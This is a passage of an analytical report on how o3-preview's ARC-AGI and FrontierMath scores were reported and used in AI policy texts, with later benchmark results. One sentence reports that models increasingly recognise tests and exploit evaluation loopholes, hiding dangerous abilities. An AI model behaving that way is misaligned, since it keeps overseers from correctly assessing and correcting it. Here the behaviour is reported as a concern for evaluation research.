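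FrontierMath appears only in the chart, and the prose refers to ARC-AGI-1 only as "a key abstract reasoning test". Bengio therefore emphasized the better-documented of the two scores.

### A result Bengio had thought out of reach

Bengio called the abstract reasoning result a breakthrough that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently. His remark is evidence about forecasters more than about o3. If the chair of the main international assessment of AI had misjudged what was possible, officials had reason to treat any expert's claim about what AI could not do as highly uncertain.

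How surprising o3's result was depends on what one expected beforehand. The report's main text, finished two weeks earlier, already lists the ARC puzzles among difficult reasoning tests on which some general-purpose systems had performed well without a chance to memorise the solutions. The note, however, describes success on the same test as impossible until recently. The two passages are compatible if "well" meant solving roughly half the puzzles, as the best entries did at the time. In that case, progress had been visible for months, and the surprise was the speed of the last step.

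### From the scores to the pace of progress

The note's central claim is that the o3 results are evidence that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate". The word "may" makes this very hard to refute, but the claim was still somewhat informative, because the main text had treated slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as all compatible with the evidence. Journalists were also reporting at the time that larger training runs had stopped yielding worthwhile gains, which the main text did not consider established. A large gain from a newer method was a good reason to give less weight to the slow scenario.

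The evidence for acceleration was weaker. OpenAI's models had scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 with GPT-4o, 18% with o1-preview, 32% with o1 and 75.7% with o3-preview's low-compute run. The successive gains were 13, 14 and 44 points, but a score between 0% and 100% tends to rise fastest in the middle of the range even when the underlying ability grows steadily. Statisticians often correct for this by using log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of puzzles solved. On that scale the three gains are 1.43, 0.76 and 1.89, so the last gain is about 1.3 times the first instead of more than three times.

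That comparison still favours o3-preview, which had six attempts per puzzle and had trained on the public puzzles. The last step came within weeks of the one before, which is some evidence of acceleration, but announcement dates are a poor guide to how long the work took, and OpenAI may have developed the two models in parallel. The scores strongly supported "remain high" but supported "accelerate" only as a possibility.

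Bengio was more specific about the cause, writing that inference scaling might overcome earlier limits. The main text describes two studies in which ability rose roughly with the logarithm of test-time compute, so that each tenfold increase added about the same amount. The two ARC-AGI-1 runs are consistent with that pattern: o3-preview gained a little over 5 points on the semi-private set for each tenfold increase in compute. Two runs are too few to establish a curve, but they suggest how quickly the cost rises as scores improve.

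Bengio acknowledged in the note that inference scaling makes models more expensive to use. He cited R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were lowering the cost. He gave no price for either model, so readers could not judge how far costs had to fall before o3's performance became affordable.

He also took the results as a reason to study whether AI speeds up AI development. The question was sensible, but the scores provided little evidence about it because none of the five tests measured AI research, although SWE-bench measures programming, which is part of that research.

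### From the scores to risks

Bengio wrote that the trends behind o3 could have profound implications for risk. He argued that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of danger from cyber and biological attacks. For example, according to the main text, one major AI company raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium" after recent advances on tests of this kind.

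This part of the note argues from precedent that higher scores could again be followed by worrying results on tests of dangerous abilities. That is a reason to run those tests on o3, but not a basis for predicting their results. The precedent concerns science and programming, which GPQA and SWE-bench measure. ARC-AGI's coloured grids and FrontierMath's problems are the least relevant to this argument, although they had produced the most striking jumps in scores.

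Bengio claimed only that the results were relevant to labour markets, loss of control and energy use. More computing per problem uses more electricity, so the link to energy is direct. The link to jobs depends on how well o3 did real work, and he acknowledged that there was no public information about that. He added that o3 might help defend against misuse, and that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new or immediate risks.

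The note ends by calling evidence on safety and security an urgent priority for AI research "in the coming weeks and months". This left the task to researchers, consistent with the report's practice of not recommending policy. But OpenAI had stopped accepting applications for early access nineteen days before publication, so anyone who had not applied would have to wait for the public release.

### How the key findings refer to the note

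Three of the report's key findings carry a dagger that refers readers to Bengio's update. The first is that capabilities have increased rapidly, and the second is that future progress could range from slow to extremely rapid. The third is the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early on weak evidence may waste effort, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared.

The same footnote appears in the executive summary beside the passage on inference scaling, and at the start of the chapters on current and future capabilities. One of those chapters lists textbook mathematics and science problems "at up to a graduate level" among the things most experts agreed AI could do. The dagger means that such a list may already be out of date.

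Adding a note was an efficient way to update a long report that could no longer be revised. It also meant that o3 strongly affected how people read the rest of the report, because a single note now qualified the findings on present ability, future progress and the difficulty of making policy. Any gap in the note's account of the scores affected those findings too.

### What the note disclosed and what it left out

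Bengio disclosed several important limits but left out three others that bear directly on the ARC-AGI and FrontierMath tests. All three were already public when the report appeared.

| Fact about the scores | In the note? | Public before 29 January 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not released o3 | Yes | Yes, from 20 December |
| o3's real-world ability was unknown | Yes, in the text | Yes, in that no public evidence existed |
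| o3 had better scaffolding and more test-time compute | Yes, in the caption, without amounts | Amounts for ARC-AGI-1 from 20 December; none for FrontierMath |
| Inference scaling is expensive | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Estimated cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle | No | Yes, from 20 December |
| Training on ARC-AGI-1's public training set | No | Yes, from 20 December |
| OpenAI's support for FrontierMath | No | Yes, from 20 December, in the paper's acknowledgements |
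| OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems and solutions | No | Yes, by 19 January |

ARC Prize published both the cost and the training in its post of 20 December, which is one of the chart's sources, so finding them required no investigation. The chart's link to the FrontierMath paper opens the latest version, which had included an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support since the day of the broadcast. The note mentions R1, so Bengio must still have been revising it in January, when the extent of OpenAI's access became public.

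The cost figures would have given officials a sense of scale that the phrase "more expensive" does not. Most of the ARC-AGI-1 gain came in the cheaper run, so including the figures would have strengthened Bengio's case that the result mattered.

Leaving out the training had the opposite effect. The reader learns that o3 made a breakthrough in abstract reasoning but not that it had been trained on public puzzles of the same type. That training weakens any comparison with OpenAI's older models, and a chart of scores over time encourages that comparison.

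Of the three omissions, the FrontierMath one matters most for trust because it concerns who controlled the test. The chart gives the FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1 lines equal weight, but a reader who knew OpenAI's role could have given the FrontierMath line less.

The main text contains two general warnings that would have covered much of this. The first is that some models had been trained on the solutions to a benchmark, so they scored well without being able to do the task elsewhere. The second is that companies often share little about a system before its wide release. The note includes neither warning, although readers needed them most there.

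None of these omissions overturns the note's main inference, which is cautious and does not depend on FrontierMath. They weaken the chart more, and the chart is easier to copy into a briefing. Three more sentences in the caption would have fixed most of the problem without delaying publication. The omitted facts had been available for between ten days and six weeks, so the evidence dilemma, which concerns facts that nobody has yet, does not apply to them.

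### The Epoch AI staff in the writing group

Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI were among the report's writers. Besiroglu responded on Epoch AI's behalf in the January dispute, so at least one writer knew that OpenAI had access to the problems.

That does not show that he or Ho drafted the note, read it or supplied the chart. The front matter lists the writing group as a whole, the group's work had formally ended on 5 December, and Bengio, the chair, had ultimate responsibility for the report. It would be unfair to conclude that Epoch AI kept its funder out of the text. The published note can still be criticized for not explaining the FrontierMath arrangement, which some of Bengio's colleagues could have done in a sentence.

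### How one outlet retold it

TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*, from 7 February 2025, kept the most important caveat, that there was no indication of how well o3 handled real-world tasks, but omitted others. It wrongly said that o3 "was assessed as part of" the report, which was put together by 96 experts. The experts had finished writing before OpenAI announced the model, and Bengio had relayed early test results that OpenAI and ARC Prize had already published.

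Bengio had also limited the comparison with human experts to some of the tests. TechRepublic combined it with the comparison to earlier models, so both seemed to apply to the same tests. This small change made the claim broader than Bengio's.

### Later editions

The UK government's page for *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists one change after publication, the addition of translations of the executive summary on 18 February 2025. It shows no correction to the note, although the FrontierMath arrangement had been public for a month by then. The page now carries a withdrawal notice only because the report moved to its own website.

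The first new assessment of capabilities came in October 2025, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Its main text does not name o3, ARC-AGI or FrontierMath. The case for rapid progress now rests on other results:

- Several models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, solving five of the six problems.
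- The best models answered about 26% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with less than 5% for models from early 2024.
- On SWE-bench Verified, the best models solved over 60% of the problems, up from about 40% in late 2024.

The last of these is hard to reconcile with the note. In January, Bengio had presented o3 as far ahead of every earlier model on tests of programming, and the main text had already put the best system at 45% on a high-quality subset of SWE-bench by August 2024. If the October baseline had included o3-preview's result from December, it would have been well above 40%. The update takes its figures from Epoch AI and evidently leaves out the announced score. Leaving it out is reasonable for a model nobody could buy, but Bengio and colleagues do not explain the choice. As a result, the update double-counts part of the jump reported in January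 by treating it as progress made during 2025.

The update supplies much of the evidence on realistic work that Bengio had identified as missing in January. In a simulated small software firm, the best AI agents completed 30% of 175 workplace tasks. They completed fewer than 40% of tasks in realistic customer service simulations, and on open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. These results come from other models and are not direct evidence about o3-preview, but they show how much a high test score can leave uncertain about a model's performance on realistic work.

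Bengio and colleagues also discuss the weaknesses of benchmarks at much greater length than the January note did. They describe contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, and cite an analysis that found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and SWE-bench Verified problems, against 18% for similar tasks from other tests. They report that rephrasing questions can cut a reasoning model's performance by as much as 65%. But the update still gives Humanity's Last Exam its own chart, and it cites "About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong" only as a numbered reference beside a general remark about known shortcomings.

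The October update makes less progress on scores that developers report themselves. Like the January report, it uses an asterisk to mark any reference that an AI company published and any preprint for which at least half the authors work for one. The mark is useful, but Epoch AI's FrontierMath paper would carry no asterisk because Epoch is a research institute, even though OpenAI had paid for the problems. The mark also doesn't distinguish a company's test of its own model from other company research. The update's main text does not advise officials to treat a developer's own score differently from an outside one.

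The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, from November 2025, covers technical safeguards and labels one of its charts better. The caption to its chart of attacks on AI models states that the success rates are "as reported by AI developers". The same label would have been correct for most of o3's scores in the January chart.

The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. Its list of key developments since the first report again leads with Olympiad mathematics and coding, and does not mention the o3 announcement. It also uses a stricter standard for coding ability than the October update, which gave the length of tasks that AI completes half the time (over two hours). The 2026 list instead cites tasks that AI can complete reliably, which take a human programmer about half an hour.

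In that list, Bengio and colleagues also raise a newer concern, that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Scores may therefore be too low or measure the wrong thing. Officials had a more ordinary problem with o3 in January 2025, because they could not tell from the chart who had run or paid for each test, or how much computing the model had used.

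## Other official documents, speeches and testimony

Only one of four prominent policy texts from the first half of 2025 mentions o3 or either test, and none gives a score, although the pace of AI was relevant to all four. The texts are the AI chapter of India's annual economic survey, a British government plan for AI, a speech by a senior American bank supervisor, and Sam Altman's written testimony to the US Senate. The Indian survey names o3 and ARC-AGI but gives only a cost. None of the four mentions FrontierMath. Governments published far more than this in 2025, and parliamentary debates, European research papers and other hearings may contain more citations.

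### India's Economic Survey: a cost without a score

India's Ministry of Finance published its *Economic Survey 2024-25* in January 2025. The last chapter, *Labour in the AI Era*, is about how AI might affect a country that, by the ministry's estimate, needs to create about 7.85 million non-farm jobs a year until 2030. The ministry argued that India still had time to prepare, because before AI could spread through the economy, developers would have to make it practical and reliable, someone would have to build the infrastructure, and costs would have to fall. It used o3 as an example of the cost problem.

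The ministry wrote that o3's "breakthrough in processing capability" came at a very high price. By its account, OpenAI spent $200,000 running ARC-AGI on its "low-efficiency model". OpenAI also asked to keep private the cost of the "high-efficiency" version, which used 172 times as much compute. The chapter does not give o3's score. It describes o3 as "mentioned earlier", but nothing earlier in the chapter mentions the model, so an editor may have cut a fuller account.

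The ministry's $200,000 figure does not match the source in its footnote, Chollet's post of 20 December. In that post, ARC Prize said the run that scored 75.7% was within its $10,000 limit. At the price ARC Prize then assumed, the run cost about $2,010 for 100 puzzles. The ministry's figure is almost exactly 100 times that, so somebody probably mistook the total for the cost of one puzzle and multiplied by 100.

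A reader who applies the ratio of 172 makes the mistake larger, concluding that the other run cost $34.4 million, about ten times ARC Prize's highest estimate.

The ministry also reversed ARC Prize's labels, in which "high efficiency" meant the cheap run. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARC de Triumph* uses them correctly, matching "low efficiency, high cost" with the score of 88% and a cost of about $3,400 per puzzle. If the ministry had meant the expensive run, $200,000 would have been the right order of magnitude, but no other run used 172 times as much compute as that one.

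The ministry therefore kept only one caveat, the cost, and overstated it a hundredfold. It did not tell readers how well o3 had done, that OpenAI had trained it on public puzzles of the same type, or that nobody could buy it yet. The correct figure would have supported the ministry's point, since even the cheaper run cost more per puzzle than a person. The error made the technology look much further from ordinary use than it was.

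Bengio had presented the same result as a sign that progress might stay fast or speed up, while the ministry used it to argue that the effects on jobs would come slowly. The two conclusions are compatible, because a model can become more capable long before most employers can afford it. However, the ministry's argument depended on costs staying high for some time, and Chollet had predicted in the post it cited that they would fall quickly.

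The ministry also omitted the post's main finding, ARC Prize's report that o3-preview showed a "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family". A box in the chapter claims that language models can reason only superficially and that developers must explicitly code anything more into them. How o3-preview adapted is disputed, but nobody had coded each puzzle's rule into it.

In the survey's preface, the ministry suggested only "tentatively" that some fears about jobs might be misplaced, and the chapter warns that complacency could have serious consequences. o3 had little to do with either judgement. The argument that there is still time rests mainly on the history of earlier technologies, the unreliability of current AI systems and the years it takes to build infrastructure, and it would be much the same without the paragraph on o3.

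### Rapid progress without the scores

The UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025, 24 days after OpenAI's broadcast. Matt Clifford, who wrote it for the government, described AI capabilities as developing at "an extraordinary pace" and judged that experts on balance expected rapid progress to continue. He did not mention o3, ARC-AGI or FrontierMath in the text or footnotes. Peter Kyle, the British minister who wrote the plan's foreword, also co-signed the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* sixteen days later. He did not mention o3 in either foreword.

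Clifford based his outlook on the computing power used to train models. He wrote that leading models in 2024 had used 10,000 times as much as those of 2019 and that growth would probably be similar up to 2029. That is about 6.3-fold growth per year. He also proposed expanding Britain's public research computing at least twentyfold. In a footnote to that proposal, he assumed that computing needs would grow more slowly, at fourfold per year, or about a thousandfold over five years.

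Clifford proposed a research facility large enough to train several AI models a year. The o3-preview scores depended partly on the computing power used during the test, so a planner who took them seriously would also have wanted to know how much computing Britain needed to run such models on hard problems.

But the omission reveals little about what Clifford thought of the scores. He had evidently gathered much of his evidence before OpenAI announced o3, since his footnotes cite interviews with business leaders from August 2024 and web pages that he or his team consulted between October and 3 December. He also argued that underinvesting in AI would be riskier for Britain than overinvesting, a claim that no test score could settle. He called this an "asymmetric bet" and thought it worth making even if progress slowed.

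In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), written for a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive named neither o3 nor any test. He wrote that computers had once needed about 20 years to beat humans at a new benchmark, then five, and now one or two, but he gave no examples. ARC-AGI-1 took longer than one or two years. Chollet published it in 2019, and o3-preview passed ARC Prize's 85% threshold five years later. FrontierMath was only six weeks old at the time of the broadcast, and o3-preview still failed about three-quarters of its problems.

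Altman came closest to discussing the December results when he made a general claim about inference scaling. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that OpenAI had shown how to get gains from the resources used to run it. He called the scaling laws "incredibly precise" but gave senators no data to check this.

Why he left out the scores is unknown. Sixteen days before the hearing, ARC Prize had published much lower scores for the released o3, so quoting 87.5% might have prompted awkward questions about which version of o3 he meant. He may also have thought that a forecast would impress senators more than a puzzle score. He recalled that Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, had told the Senate in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. He wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching it during President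 Trump's term.

A mention of o3 in the congressional record does not necessarily refer to the December scores. In CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, a Georgetown University researcher who had served on OpenAI's board listed o3 with Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 4 as examples of "frontier AI", the most advanced general-purpose systems. Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 date from the spring of 2025, so the witness almost certainly meant the version of o3 that OpenAI was selling by then. A simple search for "o3" would find this testimony, but it contains no information about what o3-preview could do.

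### Texts that rely on other evidence

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a speech given on 18 February, Michael Barr, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described two possible futures. In one, AI gradually makes existing work more productive. In the other, it directs scientific research itself, and some workers lose their jobs. Although Barr said advances had "accelerated rapidly" over the past few years, neither the speech nor any of its 37 footnotes mentions o3, ARC-AGI or FrontierMath.

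For the gradual future, Barr cited experiments on how AI tools affected people's output in customer service, writing and programming. For the transformative one, he supported the idea of AI as a scientist with articles from December 2023 to December 2024 about systems that ran experiments or generated research. Before introducing either future, he mentioned speculation that AI agents could lead to a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He cited an October 2024 commentary published by RAND, an American research organisation, as evidence that AI was already improving its own research and development.

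Unlike Clifford, Barr had clearly updated his evidence after the o3 broadcast, since his footnotes include news reports from January and February 2025. He cited one of them, a BBC article on DeepSeek, for the point that the leading firms' advantage might shrink if AI became effective, widely available and cheap. In closing, he named advances in open-source models as a sign of how new the technology was. DeepSeek's R1 had therefore probably affected how he described the industry's future, but there is no visible sign that o3 had.

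Barr chose sensible evidence for his purpose. A bank supervisor needs to know how AI will change firms, workers and markets, and experiments on real work address that more directly than ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles do. The scores could have helped him judge how likely the transformative scenario was, but he gave no probabilities and said his scenarios were not predictions.

Timing alone rules out any influence from o3 on some texts. The OECD published its AI capability indicators, nine scales meant to help policymakers compare AI with human abilities, in 2025, but it finalised the ratings in November 2024, the month before the o3 broadcast. Its experts placed language models no higher than the threshold between levels 2 and 3 on the language scale because the models could not do "well-formed analytical reasoning", invented false information and could not keep learning as they went along.

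o3-preview's scores were relevant to the first of these weaknesses, so an official who consulted the ratings in 2025 got a picture of AI reasoning that was already out of date. But the scores might not have changed the rating. The OECD requires a system to show most aspects of a level consistently and reliably, and a result that took up to 1,024 attempts per puzzle is weak evidence of reliability. Neither test measured invented facts or lasting learning.

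In the United States, the boldest official proposal about AGI also came before o3. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o3. MeriTalk reported that its top recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which the commission defined as AI at least as good as people in every area of thought. The commission was still promoting the idea in February 2025, and someone who knew only that could easily think o3 had prompted it.

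Lawmakers used varied evidence in later hearings. At a U.S. House of Representatives (2025) hearing on 25 June, Representative Krishnamoorthi played a clip from the film *The Matrix* to illustrate AGI and said that China was making an all-out push to dominate it. By *Shaping Tomorrow*, a House hearing on 17 September, lawmakers could cite impressive AI results newer than o3's. Representative Burlison submitted the only article listed in that hearing's index of documents, Google's account of AlphaEvolve, a system that designs algorithms.

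### How the scores reached policy readers indirectly

Officials could have learned of the scores from commentary even if they never cited them. Within about a week of the broadcast, the legal scholars Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib had published *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* (2024) on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They wrote that o3 had overturned the story that AI development had reached a plateau. They compared its 87.5% on ARC-AGI with a human benchmark of 85% and described the benchmark as a test of "genuine intelligence".

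This reading went well beyond the evidence, and Chollet had already warned against equating passing ARC-AGI with achieving AGI. o3-preview's result was a good reason to doubt that progress had stalled, but one benchmark could not show that AGI was inevitable.

Press reports could also make the scores look more official than they were. TechRepublic wrote that a report "published by the U.K. government" said o3 had made a breakthrough on abstract reasoning. That wording makes Bengio's signed opinion sound almost like a British government finding. A count of official citations based on press coverage would include governments that had never endorsed the claim.

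In March 2025, ARC Prize recommended to the White House that the United States support independent organisations that evaluate AI, set up a federal hub for benchmarking and lead on global standards. After the White House released its AI Action Plan in July, ARC Prize (2025) announced that the final version included all three recommendations.

That is ARC Prize's own account of its success, and as an independent evaluator it had an interest in the outcome. The recommendations are also so broad that other organisations could have made them, so a match does not prove that ARC Prize persuaded anyone. The o3 result may still have helped by making a small nonprofit better known in Washington. If so, the scores influenced whom officials listened to about AI testing more than what they believed about the pace of AI.

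ARC Prize later held a briefing with the Congressional Staff Association on Artificial Intelligence, which 46 people attended, according to the ARC Prize event page. The invitation described benchmarks as early indicators of turning points in AI development that policy debates may not yet reflect. Staff who accepted this would have had reason to take results like o3-preview's seriously, but the page does not record whether the briefing changed anyone's mind.

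### Did the scores change officials' views?

A citation is weak evidence of influence. India's finance ministry cited o3 for an argument it could have made without it, while an official might have changed their mind after a private briefing and never mentioned o3 in print. Showing that the scores changed official thinking would require knowing what officials believed beforehand and ruling out other causes. Bengio described his surprise in his note, but he was an independent scientist, and no similar account is known from the ministers who received his report.

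Other causes are hard to rule out because several events happened close together. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office. Altman had published a blog post about two weeks earlier. India's finance ministry summarised it as a prediction that OpenAI would have "AI workers" ready for offices by the end of 2025. The table shows how the effects of these influences might differ.

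| Possible influence | What officials would probably revise | Where and when the change should appear |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview's scores | Expected reasoning ability and the importance of test-time compute | Many countries, from 20 December 2024 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | China's position, the cost of AI and the role of open models | Many countries, from 20 January 2025 |
| Company leaders' forecasts | Expected dates for AGI or for AI that replaces workers | Wherever officials follow those leaders, both before and after the broadcast |
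| The new US administration | Willingness to regulate | Mainly the United States, from 20 January 2025 |

Company leaders have the clearest visible influence on these texts. The Indian chapter cites Altman's blog post as its first piece of evidence and again later, but mentions o3 only once, thirteen pages in. Barr borrowed his most vivid image of advanced AI from Amodei. This is unsurprising, since officials can plan for the date and consequence given in a forecast, but have to do a good deal of interpretation before they can use a puzzle score.

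But company leaders' forecasts were not entirely independent of the scores. Altman knew o3-preview's results before the public did, and they may have made him more confident. The scores could therefore have indirectly influenced officials who believed him, an effect that an analyst would miss by treating his forecasts purely as a rival explanation.

Politics explains the change of tone in Washington better than the scores do. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad wish in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulation in the administration or Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* described the May hearing as a notable shift for Altman, who had openly embraced calls for regulation at a Senate hearing two years before. Higher test scores alone would not predict that shift, because evidence that AI was advancing faster could have led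 a company to ask for more oversight just as easily as for less.

Legislation also shows no sign that the scores had an effect. As of June 2025, Congress had enacted no law giving the federal government broad authority to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Lawmakers did not necessarily ignore the scores, since they may have taken faster progress seriously and still preferred light regulation.

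Comparing countries would help to separate some of these causes. Britain and India did not change government in January 2025, so a new administration at home could not explain a similar shift in their officials' expectations. The comparison would not separate the effects of o3 and R1, because news of both models reached every country. The best evidence for that would be official forecasts revised between the two announcements, from 20 December to 20 January, which could reflect o3 but not R1. Altman's blog post also appeared in that period and could have influenced them too.

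Dated drafts would be better evidence than published texts. If Clifford's team added the words "extraordinary pace" after 20 December, that would suggest the broadcast prompted them, while an October draft that already contained the words would rule that out. Interviews could explain why drafters made a change, but people asked months later might credit whichever event they remembered best.

Researchers could also measure how persuasive the scores are. They could ask officials what they expect from AI, randomly assign them to briefings with or without the o3-preview scores, and then ask again. A third group could receive the scores together with the costs, the training on public puzzles and OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, which would show how much those caveats matter to officials. This experiment would not show what happened in early 2025. The best evidence on that is probably in the briefing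 papers that ministers and legislators received before 20 January, which would show whether anyone had told them about the scores before R1 dominated the news.

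## What later scores say about the December signal

Two forecasts based on the o3-preview scores can now be checked against nearly two years of later results. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that progress might stay fast or accelerate. On the day of the broadcast, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's post that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute, and that it was still possible to build hard tests that require no expert knowledge. Both forecasts have been fairly accurate, but nobody properly tested Chollet's 30% figure, and whether progress accelerated depends on the starting date.

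### How long public models took to catch up

Public models took between six weeks and a year to match the December scores, depending on the test and on who ran it.

| December score | Model that matched it | Date | Time since the broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 25.2% | o3-mini, 32% in OpenAI's own test | 31 January 2025 | 6 weeks |
| FrontierMath, 25.2% | ChatGPT agent, 27% | 17 July 2025 | 7 months |
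| FrontierMath, 25.2% | GPT-5, 27% in Epoch AI's test | 7 August 2025 | 7½ months |
| ARC-AGI-1, 87.5% | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview, 87.5% | 18 November 2025 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-1, 87.5% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5% | December 2025 | 12 months |

The six-week figure relies on OpenAI's test of o3-mini, which scored only 11% when Epoch AI tested it. The July date comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which introduced a model that could browse the web and run code. OpenAI ran that model on FrontierMath 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers. The GPT-5 date is the firmest because Epoch AI ran the test itself. GPT-5 scored 25% at medium effort and 27% at high effort.

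Epoch AI also recorded 29% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by October 2025. Google had no access to the private problems, so a model could reach that level without its developer having seen the answers. This makes it easier to believe that o3-preview did so ten months earlier, but doesn't prove it.

On ARC-AGI-1, the forum comment *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview the same score as o3-preview's high-compute run. Google still called that model a preview, so December 2025 is the safer date for a match by a publicly released model. o3-preview's low-compute score took almost as long to match, with Gemini 3 Pro reaching 75%, less than a point below it, in November 2025.

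The lags reflect business decisions as well as technical progress. OpenAI could have sold o3-preview early in 2025, but at a price few customers would have paid. Officials who saw the December scores had at most a year's warning of what the public would be able to buy.

The same score may also mean less in a later model. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that AI companies now tune their systems to the logic of these puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues could not tell whether larger models' gains came from better reasoning, contaminated training data or optimisation for the benchmark. They also describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a specialised network with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the released o3's 53%, though it can do almost nothing else.

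### Chollet's 30%

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids of the first version but uses harder rules. Many have several steps, each depending on the result of the one before, and some apply only in certain contexts.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 72.8% | 17.6% |
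| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 86.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | about 96% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 89.0% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The values come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5* comparison page, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, the survey by Vahdati and colleagues, and ARC Prize's *Results*. OpenAI had already reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

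No ARC-AGI-2 score for o3-preview at high compute seems to be public, so the other models in the table can only suggest what it would have been. GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored about as well as o3-preview's high-compute run on ARC-AGI-1, and both got more than 50% on ARC-AGI-2. If o3-preview had followed the same pattern, Chollet would have been wrong.

o3-preview would probably have done worse on ARC-AGI-2 than later models did. Their developers had months to study the test's public puzzles, while OpenAI built o3-preview before the test came out. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on puzzles from the first version, which probably helped it less with the second. Chollet's forecast may well have been right, but neither the high scores of later models nor the low score of the released o3 can settle whether it was.

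His prediction that a smart person would score over 95% is also hard to check. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's contest, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. This is partly because ARC Prize used those trials to select the puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues give the average test-taker's score as 60%. These figures describe a whole group and an average test-taker, so they don't show whether a smart person would score as high as Chollet predicted.

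The puzzles stayed hard for systems that were cheap to run much longer than for expensive ones. In the 2025 contest, which limited entrants' computing power, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries and the best scored 24%. The winners reached that score using hundreds of thousands of artificial examples.

### Tests that are easy for people

Chollet's claim that it was still possible to build tests that are easy for people but hard for AI remained true for at least fifteen months. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the best models barely scored on it. ARC-AGI-3 followed on 25 March 2026, and ARC Prize (2026) announced that people scored 100% on it and frontier AI scored 0.26%.

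ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the best model at launch, with 0.37%. A revision of ARC Prize's paper in April raised the best launch score to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

These percentages depend on how many actions a model takes to complete each level, so they are not shares of games won. The score for each completed level is (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. According to The Decoder, the baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players, so the average person would score well below 100% under the same formula. "Humans score 100%" means that people could solve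 every game, while the AI percentage also penalises extra actions.

Even so, the launch scores were very poor. ARC Prize planned to stop a model after five times the human number of actions. With that limit, any completed level would earn at least 1/25, or 4%, so a total of 0.37% would mean Gemini had completed levels carrying less than a tenth of the total weight.

Scores stayed low for a few months and then rose very quickly. The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize uses the same minimal harness for other companies' models, so this is the score that can be compared with theirs.

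Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which lets a model use its developer's memory features. The standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining the model's earlier reasoning and compressing long histories tripled GPT-5.6's score. Some of the gap between people and AI at launch therefore came from the harness, since people playing the games keep their train of thought between moves.

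By November 2026, ARC Prize's table listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. These scores may come from the second harness, so they don't necessarily mean that any model has passed 62.7% by a wide margin on the standard one.

Each new test in the series has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 came out in November 2019, and o3-preview passed 85% on it five years later. Gemini 3 Deep Think came within half a point of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 eleven months after that test's release. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months on the more generous harness.

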